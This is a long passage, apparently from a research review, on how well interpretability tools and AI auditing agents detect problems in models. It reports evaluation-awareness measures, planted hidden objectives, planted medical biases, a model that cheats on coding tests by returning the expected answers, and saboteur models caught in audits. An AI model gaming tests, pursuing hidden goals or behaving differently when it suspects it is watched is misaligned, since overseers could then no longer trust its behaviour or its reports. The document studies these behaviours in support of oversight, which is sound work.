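The false positives support the same conclusion. The researchers flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Both conversations were about designing evaluations, so the NLA had apparently picked up their topic, much as feature 4127 fires when a customer writes "lied". The researchers treat 4% as an approximate noise level, but with only 50 transcripts the real rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%. The 26% for SWE-bench Verified is well above that range, and the 16% for destructive coding is only just above it.

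The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each token has an independent chance $q$ of producing a flagged explanation, the chance of flagging a transcript from $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If 4% of transcripts are flagged with 50 tokens, $q$ is about 0.08%. With 500 tokens and the same $q$, 34% would be flagged. The increase would probably be smaller in practice because real tokens aren't independent, but the model's beliefs would be the same in both cases.

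Sampling can miss awareness too. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA measure detected suspicion. These statements were a small part of a long response, so the 50 sampled tokens often missed them. Even the explanations for tokens right beside them showed no awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is not calibrated, so a result of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions.

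### What an auditor can write in a report

It is easy to lose that warning between a technical paper and its summary. Anthropic tells general readers that on SWE-bench Verified, NLAs indicate that Claude "is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems". This turns a relative measure into a statement of how often the model held a belief. An auditor should keep the two apart:

| Evidence | The auditor may write | The auditor may not write |
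|---|---|---|
| One explanation contains "this is a safety evaluation context" | At one token, the NLA's explanation described the conversation as a safety evaluation. | The model knew that we were testing it. |
| The measure is 26% on a benchmark and under 1% in ordinary use | Explanations referred to testing more often on the benchmark than in ordinary use. | The model believed it was in a test on 26% of the problems. |
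| No flags among 50 sampled tokens | We found no references to testing in the 50 explanations we sampled. | The model did not suspect a test. |
| More realistic prompts lower the measure | References to testing became less common when we made the prompts more realistic. | The model behaved well because it suspected a test. |

The claims in the last column may be true, but the evidence beside them doesn't establish them. To establish the last one, the auditor would have to change the model's apparent suspicion and see whether its behaviour changed too. In the refund case, the auditor could report that explanations at several tokens described the reply as knowingly false, then test whether it was by repeating the conversation with a refund that did go out.

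### Reading activations in production

Developers have reasons to use these tools before the tools are fully reliable. In his team's December 2026 statement of priorities, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

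Lindsey writes that translating internal activity into text is proving feasible, and that Anthropic is starting to base production monitors on such tools. His team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The evaluation-awareness results support that caution. If a monitor wrongly flagged 4% of a million coding sessions, staff would have 40,000 false alarms to investigate. On the blackmail test, the measure missed suspicions that the model had stated openly in the transcript, where an ordinary reader would have caught them.

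An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A monitor that uses an NLA would have to sample from long transcripts, and could miss a brief sign of trouble. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. A model with a planted backdoor, which makes it misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input, may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. The researchers don't know whether an NLA would find such a trigger.

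## What happens when people use interpretability tools to examine a model?

Researchers know more about how often labels and written explanations are wrong than about how people use them. Almost all the controlled experiments tested older tools, which explain small models that predict things like incomes or apartment prices. Researchers have watched a few people use feature dashboards, but no published experiment appears to have given auditors the same language model with different dashboards to see whether their conclusions changed. The older experiments are still useful because the researchers knew what was wrong with each model and could count how many people noticed.

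### An odd spike at age 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant had a notebook with the data, the model and charts from one of two popular tools. One chart ranked the model's inputs, such as age and education, by importance. Another plotted the effect of a single input, and a third broke down the prediction for one person.

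Six participants used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_{\text{age}} + f_{\text{education}} + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of a high income, $b$ is a constant, and each $f$ is a score that the tool can plot. The other five used SHAP, which divides a more complicated model's prediction among its inputs. In both cases, a score is an amount added to the log-odds of a high income, not an income or a probability, so a score of 0.7 for age roughly doubles the odds.

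The researchers had tampered with the data. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average in the data, which is a common way to fill in missing values. The model therefore predicted high incomes unusually often for 38-year-olds, and the age chart had a spike there. Participants answered questions that pointed them towards this and five other problems:

| Problem | Participants who noticed |
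|---|---|
| False ages of 38 among high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice, in words and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, too old for present-day use | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples of wrong predictions to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. Even by this generous standard, participants noticed the first four problems, which were flaws in how the data had been prepared, only 11 times out of a possible 44. They rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

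Some participants saw the spike and accepted it. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP and reported the highest possible confidence. That test couldn't have exposed the problem, because it used the same altered data. If a language model writes the label "deception" from a set of top-activating texts, an auditor who checks the label only against those texts makes a similar mistake.

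Two participants relied on the tools too little. One of them couldn't work out how SHAP calculated its scores and began to doubt every answer. That was arguably better than assuming, as a colleague did, that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, who saw the same kinds of charts but couldn't explore the data themselves. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared most important. People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were just as confident in the explanations and just as willing to deploy the model. One of them, reasoning from a scrambled chart, said it made "actual sense" that a person's education, marriage and race indicated a high income. Across all groups, about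 two-thirds of participants leaned towards deployment.

Only 5.6% of people accurately explained the score axis on the chart for one person's prediction, and only 1.9% did so for each of the other two charts. About half misunderstood the axis completely, often taking the scores for the model's predictions. The standard was strict, and many of the rest fell short because they only repeated the axis title. People can compare the lengths of two bars without knowing the unit, but if they don't know what a score measures, they will struggle to say whether a spike is large enough to worry about.

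More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. Everyone in both parts of the research had a tool, so the results can't show whether people would have done better without one.

### Charts compared with ordinary code

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, divided 119 machine-learning practitioners among five setups and asked them five multiple-choice questions about the same income data and a model trained on it. The control group had a code notebook without built-in explanations. Two groups had static charts from a GAM or SHAP, and two had interactive dashboards that let them filter the data, edit a person's details and see how the prediction changed.

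| Setup | Correct answers | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1 to 7) | Hints opened (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code notebook only | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GAM charts | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

People with a tool answered about two in five questions correctly, and people without one answered about three in five. Random guessing would have scored 40%, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct. The groups with tools scored barely above that, though they weren't choosing at random and often picked wrong answers that looked right on the charts.

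One question showed a bar chart of how much each input raised or lowered the prediction for one person, with the prediction cropped out. A tempting wrong answer was that the model predicted a low income because the constant $b$ had a large negative bar. Participants had to consider all the bars to see that the positive ones outweighed it.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. People can get such an answer from a ready-made chart within seconds. People in the control group more often read documentation and wrote their own code, which kept them thinking about the problem longer.

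The experiment can't separate the effect of the charts from that of this extra work. The control group also opened about twice as many hints as people with static charts, and one of those hints contained a chart the other groups had seen from the start. Hints alone don't explain the gap, because people with interactive dashboards opened even more and scored no better than those with static charts. The control group's average time is also rough, with a standard deviation of 17 minutes.

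Participants found the interactive dashboards tiring, though the researchers had expected the dashboards to make them think more carefully. One participant complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". This is a reason to doubt that an auditor will catch a wrong label just because the dashboard has enough controls for checking it.

Participants were poor judges of their own performance. Those with more correct answers tended to be less confident in them, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). People who found their setup easier to use put in less effort and opened fewer hints. A development team that tests a dashboard by asking users whether they like it could therefore favour a design that encourages people to stop too early.

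### Seeing how a model works can hide its mistakes

In the income experiments, participants with different tools also did different amounts of work and sometimes examined different models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) isolated the effect of what was on the screen. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Within each experiment, everyone who had the model's help saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some also saw how the model had calculated the price, for example by adding $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot.

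People who saw the calculation for a model with only two inputs were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw a model with eight inputs and no calculation. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone because it didn't account for how few people could live there. In the first two experiments, people who could see the calculation stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the calculation showed the cause of the mistake.

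One possible reason was anchoring. Participants in those experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and people who could see the calculation guessed higher for the odd apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues removed the guessing step in the fourth experiment, and people who could see the calculation still did worse, so the guess can't be the whole explanation.

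The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people made better estimates, and those who could see the calculation no longer did measurably worse than those who could not. The disadvantage also did not appear in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model. Both results are consistent with distraction, though the researchers did not record where people were looking.

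The participants were members of the public using one kind of model, and the calculation was not really evidence about whether an apartment was unusual. The texts on a feature dashboard are more useful because they can directly contradict a feature's label. Still, the experiments show that understanding how a model works and noticing when it is wrong are separate abilities. An auditor could learn to predict what a tool will display without getting better at spotting its errors.

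### Looking for a problem that nobody has described

The questions in the first income study pointed participants towards each problem, but an auditor looking for unintended behaviour usually has no such help. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a program that identified dog breeds.

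Some versions of the program relied on a spurious cue, meaning something in the training images that went with one breed but had nothing to do with the dog, such as a text tag. The researchers told one group that there might be spurious cues and did not tell the other. Participants saw either the program's predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation:

- Highlighted pixels marked the parts of the image that most affected the prediction.
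- Concept scores measured how much the prediction depended on ideas that a person had chosen to test, such as floppy ears.
- Influential examples were the training images that had most affected the prediction.

The table gives the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| What people saw | Sound program, not told | Sound program, told | Faulty program, not told | Faulty program, told |
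|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People leaned towards rejecting the faulty model only when they had both the concept scores and the warning. Somebody has to think of a concept before it can be scored, so a person who doesn't suspect the tag won't ask for a "tag" score. In separate tests, scores for the other concepts looked much the same whether or not a model relied on a spurious cue.

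Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who didn't know what to look for, which may be slightly too harsh. People who saw highlighted pixels or concept scores without the warning gave the sound program a median rating of 4 out of 5 and the faulty one a 3, so the explanations may have made some of them hesitate. But medians on a five-point scale are crude, and people who saw only predictions and knew about possible cues rated the faulty program higher than the sound one, which suggests a good deal of noise.

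Highlighted pixels also often marked a spurious cue in the image even when the model did not rely on it, so a person who trusted them could have reported a fault the model didn't have.

Concept scores only cover concepts that someone chose in advance. An auditor with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can partly avoid this problem by listing the features that were active in a conversation. But an auditor who only searches the feature labels for "lying" can still miss features they didn't think to look for.

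### The few studies with feature dashboards

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) came closest to observing an audit with a feature dashboard, though they used a vision model. Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers investigated mistakes by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their screen listed SAE features in order of estimated contribution to a prediction, each with a short description, its activation and some images that activated it strongly. Participants first worked with this information alone, then got a slider that could switch a feature off or double its strength.

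In one task, text written over an image misled the model. In the other, changing a man to a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. Seven of the eight participants identified the first problem, and all eight identified the second. Everyone corrected the predictions in both tasks using the slider, though some did so without having identified what was wrong or which feature was responsible.

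A successful intervention can make an explanation look better supported than it is. For example, an auditor who stops a model from inventing refunds by turning down feature 4127 may still be wrong about what the feature represents.

All eight participants used the slider to test their ideas, and six based their trust mainly on how the model responded rather than on whether an explanation sounded plausible. This is encouraging, but everyone got the slider second, and Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that practice with the task could account for some of the change. They also showed participants the correct answer for each image, which an auditor wouldn't have when checking whether a model had lied.

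In the ConceptViz experiment, Li and colleagues asked 12 computer science students to use a dashboard for language-model features, first to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and then to explore a subject of their own choice. Besides the usual texts and steering controls, the dashboard plotted how strongly a feature fired on each text against how closely the text matched the feature's label. A text far from the diagonal suggested that the label might be wrong. In a demonstration with an expert user, the plot drew attention to a feature that was labelled as being about plants but also fired on "plant" in the sense of a factory.

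The students gave every part of the dashboard an average rating above 4 out of 5, and some singled out the display of mismatches as useful. The researchers did not report how many students chose a suitable feature or noticed a wrong label, and they had no comparison group using a different dashboard. Given what happened with the income data, high ratings for ease of use are weak evidence of whether the students' conclusions were right.

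Other experiments used different tools or tasks. According to Labarta and colleagues, only ConceptViz and one other work had previously measured how steering affects the people using it. The other work asked 190 people whether they could perceive changes in the emotion of a text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dashboard that Chen and colleagues built in 2024 to show users a chatbot's internal estimates of their age, gender, education and social class. Seeing these estimates helped people expose biased behaviour. This result is promising for showing people a model's internal state, but the dashboard did not use SAE features. The experts who labelled Gemma 2 features on Neuronpedia used a real feature dashboard, but they were asked to describe features, not to reach a conclusion about the model.

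### A hidden objective and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing game with human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this objective.

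The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included examining SAE features, trying prompts designed to draw out the behaviour, and searching the training data.

The game shows that people can uncover a hidden objective when they have enough access, but not how much the SAE features helped. The successful teams also had the training data, which included documents about the flaws of reward models, and they could have learned a lot from those documents without using the features.

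Four teams are also too few to rule out luck or differences in skill. Even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail would be the one with the least access. And the game did not compare dashboards, so it can't show whether a different layout would have led a team to accept a wrong label or reject a correct one. To find out, researchers would have to give many auditors the same model, data and tools, and change only how the dashboard presents them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices.

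## Do better tools lead AI auditors to better conclusions?

To learn which tool helps an auditor, researchers need many audits of the same model in which only the tool changes. People are poorly suited to this because once a team learns what the researchers planted in a model, it can't repeat the audit without that knowledge. An AI agent starts each audit with no memory of the last one, so researchers can run it hundreds of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes early auditing agents, including one that held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found seven of 10 planted behaviours.

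An agent can still have the answer in advance if its training data included a paper about the experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor for one game because it was unfamiliar with the paper that introduced the game.

Agents are imperfect substitutes for people. In these experiments they received each tool's output as text, so the results can't show how a person responds to a histogram or the layout of a page. Agents don't get tired after 200 features, and nobody holds them responsible for the report. An expert might also use a tool that an agent neglects. But developers use agents in real audits, so it matters what causes agents to reach wrong conclusions.

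### Chat alone against 12 tools

Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, audit the 56 models in AuditBench. The agent could always chat with the model, and in all but one condition it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit 10 guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the 10 was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, so 896 runs lie behind each overall percentage:

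| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied openings that the model's reply must begin with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Replies from the model when steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

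The three best tools work without access to the model's activations. In each, a second language model writes up to 100 different prompts, and the agent gets all the results at once. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three methods, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, about the same as with chat alone. The gain therefore came from having a second model write many prompts.

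Sparse autoencoders made little difference. The tool listed the labels of the most active features on 50 standard prompts, after a language model had removed labels that were about grammar or didn't fit together. It helped with one model, which was sceptical of laws regulating AI. Labels about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and it found the behaviour in eight of 16 runs instead of one. But the agent found it in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the prompt-writing tools.

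The results also depended heavily on how the researchers made the models. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is most like a future model with a real problem.

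AuditBench provides little evidence about unsupported explanations, because an agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so an agent can't wrongly flag a harmless one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that were openly trying to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging, but a process that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

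### Why informative output did not produce the right answer

Some tools did well when the researchers tested their output separately but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. When they could choose the opening words of the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing new.

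Agents also investigated false leads, because steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have. This resembles a clinician's commission error, except that the agents spent effort on the wrong output without necessarily believing it.

Even accurate evidence did not always lead agents to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE labels included a good clue, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check for that kind of cheating. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Summaries described this change, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

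An accurate label may therefore not help an auditor who doesn't know what to test next. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better.

### Did summaries redirect the agents' attention?

The summaries came from Petri, an open-source program in which one language model tests another in a series of scenarios. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 scenarios three times on each model. Another language model scored the conversations for concerning or bizarre behaviour and summarised them, and the researchers kept the 50 with the highest scores. The agent could read all 50 summaries and open any full conversation, much as an auditor can read a feature's label and then look at the texts it is based on.

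For two behaviours, the summaries had large and opposite effects:

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

The summaries changed which problem the agent was likely to miss. A researcher who averaged the results for these two behaviours would conclude that the summaries barely mattered, because the 24 extra successes and 23 extra failures almost cancel out.

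The gain probably came from Petri's long test conversations, which can bring out behaviour that agents find only inconsistently with single questions. The loss was in detecting the concern for animals, which agents found in nearly every run with chat alone. Petri's standard scenarios mostly offer the model a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage, so they probably gave it few reasons to discuss animals.

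Agents that read the summaries sent the model about a third as many test messages as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, they used the messages to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. This fits the explanation that the summaries redirected the agents' attention, just as radiologists looked less often at cancers that an AI had missed. That would be an omission error, since the summaries could all be accurate and still not mention animals.

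However, the experiment doesn't establish that explanation. To test it, researchers would have to give agents the summaries and make them send the usual number of messages. The limit of 10 guesses could also have contributed, because an agent that used several guesses on ideas from the summaries had fewer left for its own. The choice of scenarios may matter more than the summaries, since agents that read the same 50 conversations in full might have overlooked the animals just as often.

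### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

Planted behaviours may be a poor guide to problems that arise on their own. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour that models already had. For example, when Google's open model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script, it said in 26 of 30 replies that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the real range is 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When an investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies.

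Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of counterfactual test in a system called CHIVE, which looks for surprising behaviour and runs roughly 10 to 15 such edits on each case. They turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the actual change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded those in between.

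A second agent, the predictor, then read the original conversation and gave the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None could run the edit or change the model's activations, since that would give away the answer. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one (with ties counting as half):

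$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{true}} > p_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{true}} = p_{\text{false}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
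| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA made Gemini's much worse. Allowing more tool calls or more tokens per call didn't help Opus. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, but it found none. The auditor's weakness in AuditBench therefore can't be the only reason tools fail to help.

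### Explanations that rarely named a cause

Karvonen and colleagues took 479 claims for which the edit did change Gemma's behaviour, and had a language model search the NLA's explanations for a statement of the cause. It found one for three claims, or 0.6%. Searching every token's explanation, including those the predictor had not chosen, raised the figure to only 1.2%. The explanations often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor had to guess whether one caused the other.

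At least one weaker hint appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If half of all claims are true, finding a hint raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 61%. But the conversation usually contained the same information, and adding the hints to a prediction made from the conversation raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

Predictors also treated the absence of a hint as evidence. When the NLA changed Opus's answer, the change was towards "no effect" more than 80% of the time. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. An auditor who treats an inactive "deception" feature as a sign of honesty makes a similar inference.

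This inference is sometimes right. When asked for a small model to run a chatbot, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The proposed edit reminded Gemma that the chatbot had to answer in natural language. The NLA's explanations never mentioned the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't, so the predictor lowered its probability that the reminder would matter from 0.50 to 0.25, and the reminder turned out not to matter.

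In another case, an explanation led the predictor to discount evidence in the prompt. A user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel named "xqc". It had copied that name from the prompt, where it appeared only once, as a default setting for an unrelated tool. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's explanations described Gemma as listing famous streamers. The predictor lowered its probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

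CHIVE leaves out much of what an auditor can do. The predictors couldn't use steering or ablation, which dashboards offer, and anyone able to edit the prompt could run the edited version instead of predicting its effect. Karvonen and colleagues think the result matters mainly for questions no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved differently because it suspected a test but didn't say so. The effects of some edits may also be impossible to predict without running them, so the best achievable score is unknown.

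Even if these tools are only meant to suggest explanations, which auditors then test by other means, they should have to outperform a language model that has read only a description of the problem. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four cases in which an NLA had helped researchers find a cause. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the model that ignored a rigged calculator, it was always the first guess. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier.

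### An auditing game in which written explanations helped

NLAs worked better for finding a planted motivation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents the same kind of model that the four human teams had investigated. This version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had been trained to exploit errors in reward models and had learned 47 odd preferences, such as adding chocolate to recipes. To succeed, an agent had to find the common cause of these preferences and show that the model had learned that they matched documented errors in reward models.

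According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents without access to training data found the cause in 12% of runs with an NLA, and almost never with chat or SAE tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and read that this was an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented their common cause.

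A 12% success rate is still low for someone relying on a single audit. Ten independent runs would have a better chance of finding the cause at least once:

$$1 - (1 - 0.12)^{10} \approx 72\%$$

But the auditor would then have to recognise the correct report among the 10. The game doesn't show how well a person would do that.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same kind of tool could help here but not in CHIVE. A reference to reward models attracts attention because it is out of place in a conversation about an omelette. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so an explanation that mentions it is easy to overlook. The NLA also had an advantage in the game because it was a copy of the audited model.

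The benefit disappeared when agents could search the documents from the first stage of the model's training. They searched for "reward model" and found the relevant documents almost immediately, so the NLA was mostly a distraction. Agents that could search all the training data did worse than those limited to the first stage. They expected the problem to come from later training and spent most of their searches there. The extra material drew them away from an approach that worked, as the summaries had done.

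NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a habit with its cause, and even this depended on which layer of the model the NLA read. An NLA trained on activations from a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The grading may have helped too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the grader from an earlier game gave too little credit to reports based on the model's internals, so they changed its instructions and checked the new version against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand. The change is reasonable, since internal evidence should count, but only agents with tools that provide such evidence could benefit from it.

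### Planted biases in medical models

Results from one kind of planted behaviour may not carry over to another. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions. Some were more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others chose low doses for Asian patients. The researchers audited the 163 versions that had learned their bias well enough.

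The auditor, Gemma 4 31B, was given 10 sample answers, told only that the model might be biased, and allowed up to 15 turns to investigate. Another language model scored its final description of the bias from 1 to 5. Besides chat, the auditor could have one of three tools: steering towards honesty, SAE labels, or a Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. For the SAE, the researchers wrote new labels from clinical notes and dropped those with a detection accuracy below 0.55, which is barely above chance.

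All three tools helped auditors find the race bias, but steering lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21 points. With chat alone, the race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias was the hardest. When asked to think step by step, models with the race bias mentioned race as a reason in 79% of their biased answers, compared with 44% for gender and 9% for age. The tools therefore helped most clearly where the models' written reasoning was already a strong clue.

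In one audit, the Jacobian lens helped the auditor make a vague suspicion more precise. The model had chosen the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man, and the lens listed "Asians", "ethnicity", "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". With these words, the auditor identified underdosing and scored 4.44. With chat alone, it had reported only that the model's answers were unsound or dangerous, and scored 3.44. The model had also written that the patient's Asian origin might affect how he processed the drug, so the lens was not the only source of the clue.

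What the lens revealed varied with how the researchers trained the model, and not always in the same direction. Among models with the race bias, those that kept more of their medical accuracy produced more relevant words (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, those that were better at general conversation produced fewer relevant words (−0.40). Wang and colleagues point out that these correlations don't show what causes the difference. Still, they make it risky to choose a tool for a real audit based on its score on one set of test models.

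Agents also didn't use most of the turns they had for checking. With chat alone, they used an average of 3.4 of 15. They used more turns on the age bias than on the race bias, but still did worse on it.

Steering caused one of the clearest failures. When given a sample question about a patient taking valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, the steered model invented a prescription for lithium. The auditor suspected that the model had learned to associate bipolar disorder with lithium, and in one run it spent its whole budget on that idea. The auditor scored 1.00 in every run with steering and never tested whether the patient's age made a difference. With chat alone, it had noticed the model's preference for aggressive treatment and scored 3.11 on average.

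## What information helps people notice that an aid is wrong?

A wrong label on a dashboard or a wrong diagnosis printed on a heart tracing looks just like a correct one. To tell them apart, a person needs more information on the screen. Most experiments have added either an explanation of the output or a statement of how likely it is to be right.

People can score better with a new display without getting better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the rate of appropriate reliance, the share of decisions in which people follow correct advice or override wrong advice. The rate rose from 61.8% when people saw only the AI's overall advice to 66.9% when they also saw an explanation and separate advice for each type of input. But the displays changed how often people followed the AI without changing how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

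To see how this can happen, suppose that an aid is right with probability $a$, and that people follow it with probability $f$ whether or not it is right. Their rate of appropriate reliance is

$$a f + (1-a)(1-f)$$

If an aid is right 70% of the time and people go from following 70% of its advice to following 90%, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises from 58% to 66%. But the share of wrong advice they reject falls from 30% to 10%. To find out whether a display helps people notice errors, researchers have to report results separately for cases where the aid was wrong.

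### Heatmaps that revealed the mistake

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease. They assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw a heatmap of the areas on the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

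Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density, which should have exposed the bias.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

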